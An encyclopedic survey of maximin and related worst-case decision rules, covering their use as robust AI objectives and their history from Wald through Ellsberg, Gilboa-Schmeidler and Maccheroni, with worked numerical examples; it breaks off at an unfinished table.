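# Acting well under the worst of several candidate objectives: maximin targets for AI

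## Choosing when several objectives might be the right one

A maximin target is an AI objective that scores each course of action by its lowest value under any of several candidate objectives. Designers consider such targets when they can list objectives that probably include the correct one but can't tell which it is. The usual alternative is to give each candidate a probability and maximize the weighted average. Statisticians began to study choice by the worst case around 1940. Economists, computer scientists and moral philosophers later took it up, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to training language models.

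An agent may face several candidate objectives because objectives are hard to write down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains that a designer's preferences are usually too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimizes a proxy reward that only approximates them. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives three reasons for the difficulty. People find it extremely hard to turn a sense of good and bad into precise numbers, they have to do it for every state and action, and they easily confuse how good a state is in itself with how useful it is for reaching other good states.

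Designers also forget things. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it only on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. A reward function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same driving on Alice's maps, so her choice of reward is equally consistent with both, and the robot is left with a set of reward functions she might have intended. In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that sampled reward functions from this set and planned for the worst of them avoided lava more often than one that optimized Alice's reward function as written.

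### Terms

A utility function is a numerical scale of how good outcomes are. It ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. The admissible set is the set of utility functions that a designer treats as possibly correct. It may come from bounds that an expert states, from answers to questions, or from watching what people do. (Decision theorists often use "admissible" for something else: Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, applies it to options that no other option dominates.)

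Most problems for an AI involve many choices in a row. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A reward function is a utility function for such problems. It scores each state and action, and the scores add up over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing an action in each situation.

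A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an agent alternates between a start state with reward 0 and either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a policy that always reaches the good state spends about 5.26 discounted periods in the start state and 4.74 in the good state, so its total reward is about 4.74. In general, the total reward is the sum of occupancy times reward over all state-action pairs. This sum is linear in the rewards, and once a policy's occupancy measure has been computed, the policy can be scored under every reward function in an admissible set by substituting that function's rewards.

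### Three rules and one example

Write V(π, u) for the expected utility of policy π under utility function u. Averaging picks the policy whose mean V, over the probabilities of the candidates, is highest. Maximin picks the policy whose lowest V across the admissible set is highest:

maximize over π: min over u of V(π, u)

Minimax regret looks at shortfalls instead. The regret of π under u is the best value any policy could achieve under u, minus V(π, u), and the rule minimizes the largest regret:

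minimize over π: max over u of [ max over π′ of V(π′, u) − V(π, u) ]

Suppose a designer has three candidate objectives, u1, u2 and u3, and thinks them equally likely to be right. Option X has expected utility 10 under u1, 8 under u2 and 0 under u3. Option Y has 5, 5 and 4.

Suppose option X scores 10, 8 and 0 under three candidate objectives, and option Y scores 5, 5 and 4. Averaging favors X, with a mean of 6 against 4.67. Maximin favors Y, because its lowest score is 4 and X's is 0. Minimax regret compares how far each option falls short of the best achievable scores, which are 10, 8 and 4. X falls short by 0, 0 and 4, and Y by 5, 3 and 0, so minimax regret favors X, whose largest shortfall is 4 against Y's 5.

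Randomizing lowers the maximum regret further. If the agent takes X with probability p, its regret is 5(1 − p) under u1, 3(1 − p) under u2 and 4p under u3. The largest of these is smallest when 5(1 − p) = 4p, which gives p = 5/9 and a maximum regret of 20/9, or about 2.22. Randomizing does not help maximin here, because any chance of taking X lowers the score under u3, which is already the lowest.

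Regan and Boutilier call maximin policies conservative and prefer to use regret, which penalizes a policy under a given reward function only if another policy would have done better under it. X scores 0 under u3, but its regret there is only 4 because the alternative scores 4.

All three rules can give odd results. With averaging, the result depends on how the designer counts the candidates. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, discusses the classic objection to giving equal probability to possibilities one knows nothing about, which is that splitting one possibility in two changes the answer. Gustafsson's possibilities are states of the world, but the same problem arises with candidate objectives. If the designer lists u3 as three near-identical variants and weights all five functions equally, X averages 3.6 and Y 4.4. The objection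 applies when the designer chooses equal weights out of ignorance. A designer with evidence for giving each original candidate one third would divide u3's third among its variants, and the averages would stay the same.

Duplicates don't affect maximin, but it is indifferent between Y and an option that scores 9, 9 and 4, which is better under two functions and worse under none. Minimax regret can reverse its ranking of two options when a third is added. If we add an option Z that scores 0, 0 and 12, the best value under u3 rises to 12. The largest regret is then 12 for X, 8 for Y and 10 for Z, so the rule chooses Y instead of X.

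Gustafsson proved that no transitive rule can simultaneously ignore duplicates, respect dominance, keep its ranking of two options when others are added, and treat equally probable possibilities alike. Every rule therefore has some trouble of this kind, so sensitivity to counting is a weak reason to reject averaging in particular.

### Zero points and units

Adding 6 to every value of u3 doesn't change the preferences it represents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility explains, preferences fix a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can multiply it by any positive number and add any constant.

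| | u1 | u2 | u3 | Average | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 4 | 5 |
| X, with 6 added to u3 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Y, with 6 added to u3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin now picks X, 6 against 5, while averaging and minimax regret keep their verdicts. (If the agent may randomize, maximin takes X with probability 5/7 and guarantees about 7.14.)

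Adding a constant to u3 raises every option's average equally, so the gap between X and Y doesn't change. Regret subtracts one value of u3 from another, so the constant cancels. Maximin, however, compares u1's value for an option with u3's value for the same option, and that comparison is meaningless until someone fixes the zero point of each scale. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) use the term "bonus invariance" for the requirement that a bonus received whatever one chooses should not change the choice, and list the Wald criterion, another name for maximin, among the rules that violate it.

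The same thing happens in an MDP. Grand-Clément notes that scaling a reward function by a positive factor and shifting it by a constant does not change its optimal policies. But a constant added to every reward accumulates over time. With γ = 0.9, it raises the total by ten times the constant, so an extra 0.6 per step has the same effect as the 6 above.

Units, by contrast, affect all three rules. Tripling the original u3 puts Y ahead of X on the average (7.33 against 6) and also on regret, since X's shortfall grows to 12. Halving u3 after the shift by 6 changes maximin's choice back to Y (5 against 3). The candidate functions therefore need a common unit for averaging, and both a common unit and a common zero for maximin.

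Choosing the zero point and unit of each candidate function is called normalization, and a maximin target is incomplete without it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced this problem with their robot. If the designer happens to give one of two actions the value zero under every candidate, a worst-case planner takes that action unless the other is better under all of them. Suppose option Y is set to zero and option X scores 5, 3 and −4 under three candidates. The planner chooses Y, because X's worst score is below zero. If X is set to zero instead, Y scores −5, −3 and 4, and the planner chooses X. They wrote that "rewards need a reference point" and tried three: the robot's initial state, its average behavior on the training map, and a measure of the total reward available. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the right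 choice to vary with the situation.

Shifting each function so that its best achievable value is zero turns maximin into minimax regret. X then scores 0, 0 and −4, and Y scores −5, −3 and 0. A different convention rescales each function to run from 0 to 1 over the available options, so X scores 1, 1 and 0 and Y scores 0, 0 and 1. The two options tie because each has a worst score of 0. A fair coin flip between them beats both, since its expected score is 0.5 under every function.

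A badly placed zero can also make most of the objectives irrelevant. If u3 is lowered by 10, it gives the lowest score to both options, so u1 and u2 no longer affect the choice. Puppe and Schlag (2006) studied this situation for uncertain states of the world. Maximin is still the only rule that satisfies the axioms from which John Milnor derived it in 1954 when the possible payoffs in different states overlap. When some states always have lower payoffs than all the others, a rule that ignores those states also satisfies the axioms.

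### Uncertainty, disagreement and inner conflict

So far the three functions have been guesses at a single true objective. The same formula also applies when they are the objectives of three different people, or three things that one person cares about, but the justification for it differs in each case.

Under uncertainty, one function is right and the others are mistakes. X then has a one-third probability of scoring 0 on the right function. More evidence can shrink the set, and asking the designer may reveal which function is right. Maximin guarantees that, if the true function is in the set, an option's true value is at least its lowest score across the set. There is a strong case for averaging here, because it makes sense to assign each function a probability of being correct.

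When people disagree, each function is correct for the person who holds it, so there is no fact about which one is correct for everyone. X leaves the third person with 0 for certain, and the argument for Y is that it is fairer to whoever is worst off. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) sets out both positions as ways of ordering lists of utilities, with utilitarianism comparing the sums and maximin comparing the utilities of the worst-off. The weights in an average are now a judgment about how much each person's gains count, and observation can't supply them.

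Normalizing the objectives becomes the old problem of comparing one person's well-being with another's. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, point out that a utilitarian sum needs comparable gains and losses, whereas maximin needs comparable levels. Maximin is less demanding in one respect, because its choice stays the same when we apply the same increasing transformation to everyone's scale. If we take the square root of all six original scores, maximin still picks Y, but the sum switches from X to Y, with 5.99 for X and 6.47 for Y. Refusing to normalize is not neutral. Blackorby and Bossert present the theorem that if each person's scale can be transformed independently, any continuous ordering that favors changes that benefit everyone must follow one person's utility and ignore everyone else's.

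Morreau and Weymark distinguish real changes in well-being from changes in the scale that measures it, a distinction that standard social choice theory does not make. Either kind of change can produce the same table. If the third person's life really has improved by 6 whatever the agent does, that person is no longer the worst off under Y, and maximin's switch to X is sensible. If only the scale has changed, the switch is an artifact of the relabeling.

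It isn't always obvious whether several candidate objectives reflect uncertainty about one person's preferences or disagreement among several people. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer, using market research to form a probability distribution over the customer's preferences. The people in that market differ, but each robot serves only one of them, so the robot is uncertain about who its customer is. A single robot that served all of them together would face disagreement.

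The remaining case is conflict within one person's values. Someone may want both a long life and an independent one but have no rate for trading one against the other. Observing them more closely will not reveal a rate that does not exist yet, and fairness between people is not at stake because only one person is involved. A worst-case rule is appealing here because it avoids sacrificing either value completely and does not require the weights that an average would. However, it still requires measuring both values on scales with a common zero and unit, and someone who cannot weigh the two values probably cannot say what level of one matches what level of the other.

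### Conservatism, computation and manipulation

Under any of these readings, we have to weigh the protection a worst-case target offers against what it gives up. Choosing Y gives up 5 under u1 to gain 4 under u3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the robot that avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Softer criteria fall between the minimum and the average, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

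The best choice can also be hard to compute. With two options and three functions the arithmetic is quick, but a realistic MDP has an enormous number of policies, and the admissible set may be infinite. Regan and Boutilier could compute exact minimax regret only for small MDPs, and found that maximin took considerably less computation. Standard methods can fail even for maximin. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the minimum over a whole route, the result was no longer an MDP, because a route's worst-case score may not split into scores for its steps.

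If the candidate functions come from people with a stake in the outcome, those people can manipulate the target. Whoever supplies u3 can change the maximin choice from Y to X, or back, by adding a constant to all its values, without misstating any preference between options.

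## 1939 to 1989: worst-case choice when probabilities are unknown

Statisticians and economists first developed these rules for problems in which the goal is clear but the state of the world is not. The tables have the same layout, with a column for each possible state instead of each candidate objective. One utility function gives every entry, so the entries share a zero point and a unit from the start.

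### Wald's game against nature

According to the encyclopedia article *Decision theory*, the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out in 1939 that testing hypotheses and estimating quantities are special cases of one general decision problem. A statistician chooses a procedure, whose expected loss depends on the unknown true value of a parameter. Wald treated this as a game in which nature chooses the parameter and the statistician looks for the procedure with the smallest maximum expected loss. Treating nature as if it were an opponent gives a guarantee that holds whatever the parameter is. Minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the lowest utility, so this is maximin.

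Suppose a statistician sees four tosses of a coin and has to estimate its chance p of heads, with a loss equal to the squared error. The obvious estimate is the share of heads, whose expected loss is p(1 − p)/4, with a maximum of 1/16 when the coin is fair. If X is the number of heads, the estimate (X + 1)/6 has an expected loss of exactly 1/36 for every p, and no other estimate has a lower maximum. But the share of heads does better for very biased coins, with p below about 0.13 or above about 0.87.

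A Bayesian who began by treating all values of p as equally likely would also estimate (X + 1)/6. This agreement illustrates a result of Wald's. Under fairly general conditions, a minimax procedure is also the best procedure for some prior (a probability distribution held before seeing the data), namely the one that makes the statistician's task hardest. Worst-case choice of this kind therefore amounts to averaging with the least favorable weights.

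### Savage, Hurwicz and Milnor

Wald's rule can give up a lot to gain very little. Suppose a safe option yields 1 in both of two states, and a risky one yields 0 in the first state and 100 in the second. Wald's rule selects the safe option, which is better by 1 in the first state but worse by 99 in the second. Minimax regret selects the risky one. According to the biographical article *Leonard Jimmie Savage*, the statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in 1951. TU Delft's slides recommend it to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

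The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in the same year. His criterion gives weight α to an option's best payoff, 1 − α to its worst, and no weight to those in between. In the earlier example, option X, with payoffs of 10, 8 and 0, scores 10α, and option Y, with payoffs of 5, 5 and 4, scores 4 + α, so X wins when α is above 4/9.

In *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation memorandum later published in a book in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) compared these criteria by the axioms they satisfy. His list of attractive axioms is inconsistent, so every criterion violates at least one. The essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) notes that Hurwicz had published his own axiomatic treatment before Milnor's, using axioms from a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff.

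| Criterion | Ranks options by | Property it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Average payoff, with equal weights | Listing a state twice changes nothing |
| Wald | Lowest payoff | A bonus paid in one state, whatever one chooses, changes nothing |
| Hurwicz | Weighted mix of best and worst payoffs | The bonus property, and also that a coin flip between two equally good options is at least as good as either |
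| Savage | Largest regret | Adding an option doesn't change how the others rank |

The example with X and Y showed the failures of averaging, maximin and regret, but not Hurwicz's failure with coin flips. With three states and α = 1/4, a bet that pays 1 only in state A scores 1/4, as does a bet that pays 1 only in state B. A coin flip between them has an expected payoff of 1/2 in A, 1/2 in B and 0 in the third state, so it scores only 1/8. The flip spreads the prize over more states but scores lower because its best payoff is lower.

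The failure of Wald's rule is less troubling for states of the world than for candidate objectives, because a bonus in one state actually makes that state less bad. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls later debated the choice between the average and the minimum as a question of justice.

### Ellsberg's urn

All four criteria assume that the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, but people usually know something. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment concerns this kind of partial knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version with 90 marbles in an urn. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays 1 if it wins.

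| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colors, someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers I to II must think that r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. Ranking the bets by the last column of the table, however, gives exactly these preferences.

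There is some dispute about what the choices mean. The encyclopedia cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people usually assume. It also mentions Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's suggestion that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage. If so, a person with ordinary probabilities could make the same choices.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, accepted the choices as genuine preferences. In their model, a person who knows too little to settle on one probability distribution considers a set of them and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. The paper, which appeared in a journal in 1989, includes a theorem that identifies exactly which preferences have this form.

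In their framework, an option assigns a lottery to each state of the world. They keep three assumptions from expected utility theory: people can rank all options consistently, small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference, and an option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. They also weaken one standard axiom and add a new one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom, which requires that if f is better than g, a gamble between f and some option h is better than the same gamble between g and h. They require this only when h is constant, giving the same lottery in every state, a condition they call certainty independence. Ellsberg's urn shows why the restriction matters. Suppose someone prefers the red bet to the blue bet, and each is replaced by a coin flip between that bet and a bet on yellow. The flip involving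 red wins half the time if the marble is red or yellow, so it is equivalent to bet III with half the chance of winning. Likewise, the flip involving blue is equivalent to bet IV with half the chance of winning. The preference reverses because there are more yellow marbles when there are fewer blue ones, so the bet on yellow hedges the bet on blue, which a constant option cannot do.

They add the axiom of uncertainty aversion. If a person is indifferent between f and g, any gamble that picks one of them at random must be at least as good as f. Consider an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on red might have no chance of winning, and so might a bet on black, but flipping a fair coin to decide which color to bet on gives exactly a one-half chance of winning. The axiom expresses a preference for hedging, which is essentially the property that Hurwicz's criterion lacks.

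The theorem states that preferences satisfy these five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks every option f by

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where E_P is the expected value under P. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) The utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit. The set C is unique too, provided the person isn't indifferent between all options. If it has only one member, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

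To see where the minimum comes from, we represent each option as a list of utilities, one for each state, and let V be the sure utility that the person finds equally good. Certainty independence implies that adding 5 to every entry raises V by 5 and that doubling every entry doubles V. Uncertainty aversion implies that if we add two options' lists entry by entry, the V of the result is at least the sum of their separate Vs.

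Two bets can have a much better worst case together than separately. In an example from Adam Elga, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bet A loses 10 if a coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and bet B does the reverse. If the coin's bias is completely unknown, each bet has a worst-case expected value (V) of −10, but taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Someone who considers the bets separately and turns both down misses that gain.

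A function with these properties is shaped like a dome or a tent. At any point we can lay a flat plane that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The height of each plane is a weighted sum of the entries in the list. The weights cannot be negative, because improving an entry never makes an option worse, and they add up to 1, because a sure 5 is worth exactly 5. The weights are therefore probabilities, and the plane's height is an expected utility. Since V never rises above any of these planes and touches one of them at every point, V is the minimum of these expected utilities.

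Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret the set either as one person's beliefs or as the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. In the second case, their axioms imply Wald's criterion, which Wald recommended when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter." The theorem keeps the utility function fixed and varies only the probabilities. A worst case over several utility functions needs a separate argument, because certainty independence relies on options that have the same value in every column.

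### Gamma-maximin, E-admissibility and maximality

Statisticians call this rule Gamma-maximin, after Γ, a common symbol for the set of probabilities. It ranks every option, but some other rules for using the set are more permissive. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. It is maximal if no single alternative beats it under every distribution in the set.

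Troffaes compares the rules using a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%, and six options.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected at 28% | Expected at 70% | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | None |
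| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Gamma-maximin, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | None |

Gamma-maximin picks option 5, whose guaranteed 2.35 is just above option 3's minimum of 2.28. But option 5 is not the best choice for any chance of heads, because option 2 beats it when the chance is below about 41% and option 3 beats it when the chance is above 35%. Option 5 is still maximal, because neither of them beats it over the whole range.

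Randomizing removes this oddity. Taking option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80% gives an expected 2.4 on both heads and tails, which beats option 5 in both cases. A Gamma-maximin agent that may randomize chooses this mixture, which is also optimal when the chance of heads is 40%. This 40% corresponds to Wald's least favorable prior.

Maximality compares options in pairs, while E-admissibility selects the options that are best under at least one distribution in the set. Troffaes notes that the two rules agree when mixtures of options are available. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues found an exception. If the set of distributions is missing part of its boundary, comparing options in pairs can fail to identify the E-admissible ones.

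The permissive rules often leave several options, and the agent still has to choose one. The philosopher Isaac Levi used the worst case only at this stage. An agent following his procedure first discards every option that isn't best under some distribution in the set, then picks the remaining option with the highest minimum payoff. *Rationalizability under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Liu, 2013) cites Levi's 1974 work for the first step, called E-admissibility. In Troffaes's example, options 1, 2 and 3 remain, with lowest payoffs of 0, 0 and 2, so the agent takes option 3. Under this procedure, the worst-case step can't select an option that isn't best under any distribution in the set.

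A drawback of Levi's procedure is that adding an option the agent doesn't take can reverse its choice between two others, as can also happen under Savage's regret. If only options 3 and 5 are available, each is best for some chances of heads, so both remain and the tie-break selects option 5. When option 2 is added, option 5 is no longer best for any chance of heads, and the agent switches to option 3.

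### Turning down free information

Gamma-maximin also has problems when choices follow one another. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by receiving free information before a decision. Good's result can fail for someone who uses a set of probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Roger White. Someone paints over a fair coin so that the agent can't tell which side is heads. They then take a claim about which the agent knows nothing and write it on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Before the agent sees the result of a toss, the chance of heads is 1/2. If the agent looks and sees the claim, the coin landed heads only if the claim is true, so the chance of heads becomes the chance that the claim is true, which could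 be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent sees the negation instead, the chance of heads becomes the chance that the claim is false, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this widening of the range dilation.

The agent can take a bet on the toss that wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails. If the agent hasn't looked, the bet's expected value is 0.5 under every distribution in the set, so Gamma-maximin accepts it. After looking, the agent declines the bet and gets nothing, because the lowest expected value is −2 whichever side is showing. An agent that foresees this will bet without looking, and would pay any amount below 0.5 to keep the coin covered.

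The refusal is strange because no distribution in the set supports it. Someone who thought the claim 90% likely to be true would look, bet only if the claim was showing, and expect to gain 1.25. Under every distribution, looking and then choosing well is worth at least 0.5.

Some philosophers answer that dilation is reasonable. The encyclopedia compares the agent to a group of people who disagree about the claim. They all start by giving heads a probability of 1/2 and draw different conclusions from seeing the coin, and none of them makes a mistake. This explains why the agent's beliefs spread out, but not why the agent should pay to avoid evidence. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe the problem as a conflict between two compelling positions, that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational and that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs. According to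 the encyclopedia, they think part of Good's result can be kept.

Switching to Levi's procedure doesn't help here. After a look, accepting and declining are both E-admissible, and the tie-break favors declining because its lowest payoff is 0, while the lowest payoff from accepting is −2.

A more promising reply is to judge whole plans in advance. The plan "look, then bet whatever is showing" has an expected value of 0.5 under every distribution, so an agent that sticks to it loses nothing by looking. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, likewise keeps the worst-case rule but changes how agents update so that they still want to follow their plans. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, object that rules that consider a whole sequence of choices require the agent to remember its earlier decisions. A standard Bayesian avoids guaranteed losses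 without this memory.

### Choosing the size of the set

Critics often call Gamma-maximin too pessimistic, assuming the agent must consider every distribution the evidence allows. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't require this, because it derives its set of distributions from a person's preferences. *Decision making with imprecise probabilistic information* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2004) explicitly distinguishes the two sets. It describes the evidence by a set of distributions together with an anchor, a reference distribution such as a best estimate.

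Their central axiom is that people prefer an option under more precise information to the same option under less precise information, provided the anchor is the same. The condition is necessary because someone who wants to bet on white would sensibly choose an urn of unknown composition over one known to contain 1 white ball and 99 black ones.

From this and other axioms, they derived a rule that maximizes the minimum expected utility over a subset of the distributions the evidence allows. The subset can range from the whole set, which gives full pessimism, to the anchor alone, which gives ordinary expected utility. In Ellsberg's urn, the evidence allows any chance of blue from 0 to 2/3, and the natural anchor is 1/3. An agent might consider only chances from 1/6 to 1/2. The lowest chances of winning are then 1/3 for bet I, 1/6 for bet II, 1/2 for bet III and 2/3 for bet IV. The agent therefore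 still makes Ellsberg's choices, I over II and IV over III, even though it ignores the possibility that the urn contains no blue marbles.

A stronger axiom leads to a simpler formula. The agent gives weight α to the minimum expected utility over the whole set and 1 − α to the expected utility under the anchor, so α measures its pessimism. With 49%, the middle of the range, as the anchor for Troffaes's coin, option 3 scores 2.49 − 0.21α and option 5 always scores 2.35, so the agent picks option 3 unless α is above 2/3. Evidence alone does not settle how cautious a worst-case rule should be. In an example from Gajdos and colleagues, two societies with the same scientific evidence may reasonably choose different climate policies because they differ in their aversion to imprecision.

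Larger sets also take longer to learn from. Peden and colleagues compared agents in a betting game on a coin of unknown bias. In each round, a player saw four new tosses and could then bet on heads or tails, or abstain, at odds that varied at random. Each test lasted 1,000 rounds, and the coin's chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The standard Bayesian player, "Stan", started by treating every bias as equally likely. The imprecise Bayesian player started with a set of priors ranging from strong confidence in heads to strong confidence in tails. It used a version of Hurwicz's criterion, with weight 3/4 on the highest expected payoff and 1/4 on the lowest, because this had done best among imprecise rules in earlier tests.

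The imprecise player matched Stan when the coin was fair or moderately biased but earned less when the bias was extreme. One example shows why. The coin lands heads 90% of the time, eight of the first nine tosses have come up heads, and a bet on heads costs 0.7 and pays 1. Stan puts the chance of heads at about 0.82 and bets on heads. The imprecise player's estimates still run from 0.08 to 0.98, and it bets on tails. A player using Gamma-maximin would have abstained, because each bet has a negative expected payoff at some probability in that range.

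Peden and colleagues call this the Ambiguity Dilemma. A wide set represents ignorance better, but a player who uses one learns more slowly and bets worse. In the extreme case, a player whose set includes complete certainty in both directions learns nothing, and its range is still 0 to 1 after 100 heads in a row. Discarding priors that had predicted the tosses poorly did not significantly change earnings. The results are good evidence for averaging in long runs of small bets. They are weaker evidence about decisions in which one bad outcome could be ruinous, because no bet in the game could lose more than 1.

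One imprecise player did match Stan. It used the same Hurwicz weights and started from the full range of 0 to 1, which it narrowed with confidence intervals, ranges that classical statisticians calculate from the data alone. It needed a significance level of 0.5, far looser than scientists would normally accept. Its way of updating also leaves it open to a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

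## 2002 to 2015: worst-case choice over utility functions

Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent has one utility function and several candidate probability distributions. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, studied the opposite case, in which a person knows the probabilities but is unsure how good the outcomes are. This person ranks a lottery p, a list of outcomes with known probabilities, by

V(p) = min over v in W of E_p[v]

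where W is a set of utility functions and E_p[v] is the expected utility of p under v. This is the maximin rule for candidate objectives, and Maccheroni identified the preferences that have this form.

### Maccheroni's axioms

Expected utility is a sum of probabilities times utilities, so swapping their roles is mathematically natural. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms require options with the same value in every column, and these may not exist when the columns are utility functions, so Maccheroni used the best outcome instead.

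Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, restates the axioms. The person ranks all lotteries consistently, and the ranking is continuous. If two lotteries are equally good, choosing between them at random is at least as good as either. Some outcome is at least as good as every lottery, and mixing each of two lotteries with this best outcome in the same proportion doesn't change their ranking. Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they follow the formula for some closed, convex set W in which every function gives the best outcome the value 1.

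The last axiom is a weak form of independence. In expected utility theory, independence applies to mixtures with any lottery, but here it applies only to mixtures with the best outcome. Suppose a person will live either by the sea or in the mountains and has two utility functions. One gives the sea 0.6 and the mountains 0.2, the other gives the sea 0.2 and the mountains 0.6, and both give the best outcome 1. Each place has a worst-case score of 0.2, but a coin flip between them scores 0.4 under both functions, so the person prefers to flip. Full independence rules out this preference because it implies that a mixture of two equally good options is as good as either. Mixing each place with the best outcome leaves the two equally good, since a coin flip between either place and the best outcome has a worst-case score of 0.6.

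Cerreia-Vioglio defends the preference for flipping. A pessimist who picks one place already expects it to be the wrong one, so flipping a coin adds no danger and might lead to the right one. But if the coin selects the sea, the person again faces a worst-case score of 0.2 and would rather flip again. The rule therefore works only for someone who can commit to the result.

There is some evidence that people prefer to randomize. Cerreia-Vioglio cites a review by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho in which almost all of twenty experiments found that people were not indifferent to mixing. In half of the experiments, most departures from indifference were consistent with liking it. In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva call the evidence mixed because some people avoid mixtures, but they cite three studies that found explicit support for a preference for mixing.

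Setting the best outcome to 1 fixes one point on each function's scale but not the unit. If we double every shortfall from 1 under the second function, the sea scores −0.6 and the mountains 0.2, and the person chooses the mountains without flipping. In Maccheroni's theorem, W comes from a person's choices, which also determine how the functions' units compare, so the problem doesn't arise. A designer who starts with a list of candidate functions has no such choices for comparing the units.

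### Measuring every function in money

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, avoid the problem for lotteries over money. They convert each expected utility into a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery under a given utility function. The person values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts:

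V(p) = inf over v in W of v⁻¹(E_p[v])

(The infimum, written inf, is the minimum when there is one.)

An even chance of 0 or 100 has a certainty equivalent of 50 under the linear function v(x) = x. Under the square-root function, its expected utility is 5, the average of 0 and 10, so its certainty equivalent is 25, the sure amount with a utility of 5. A person who considers both functions and uses the lower certainty equivalent values the gamble at 25 and prefers a sure 30, which is worth 30 under either function.

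Without this conversion, the choice would depend on the units. The gamble scores 50 and 5 under the two functions, and the sure 30 scores 30 and about 5.5, so maximin picks the sure 30. If we multiply the square-root function by 100, the gamble scores 50 and 500, the sure 30 scores 30 and about 548, and maximin picks the gamble. The gamble's certainty equivalents are still 50 and 25, because the inverse function v⁻¹ undoes the multiplication, as it would undo any constant we added.

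The rule explains a well-known violation of expected utility theory. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, more than half of 95 people chose A over B and D over C in the table below. C and D are A and B with each chance of winning cut to a quarter, so under independence anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce this pattern with two utility functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8.

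| Option | Worth under the exponential function | Worth under the power function | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
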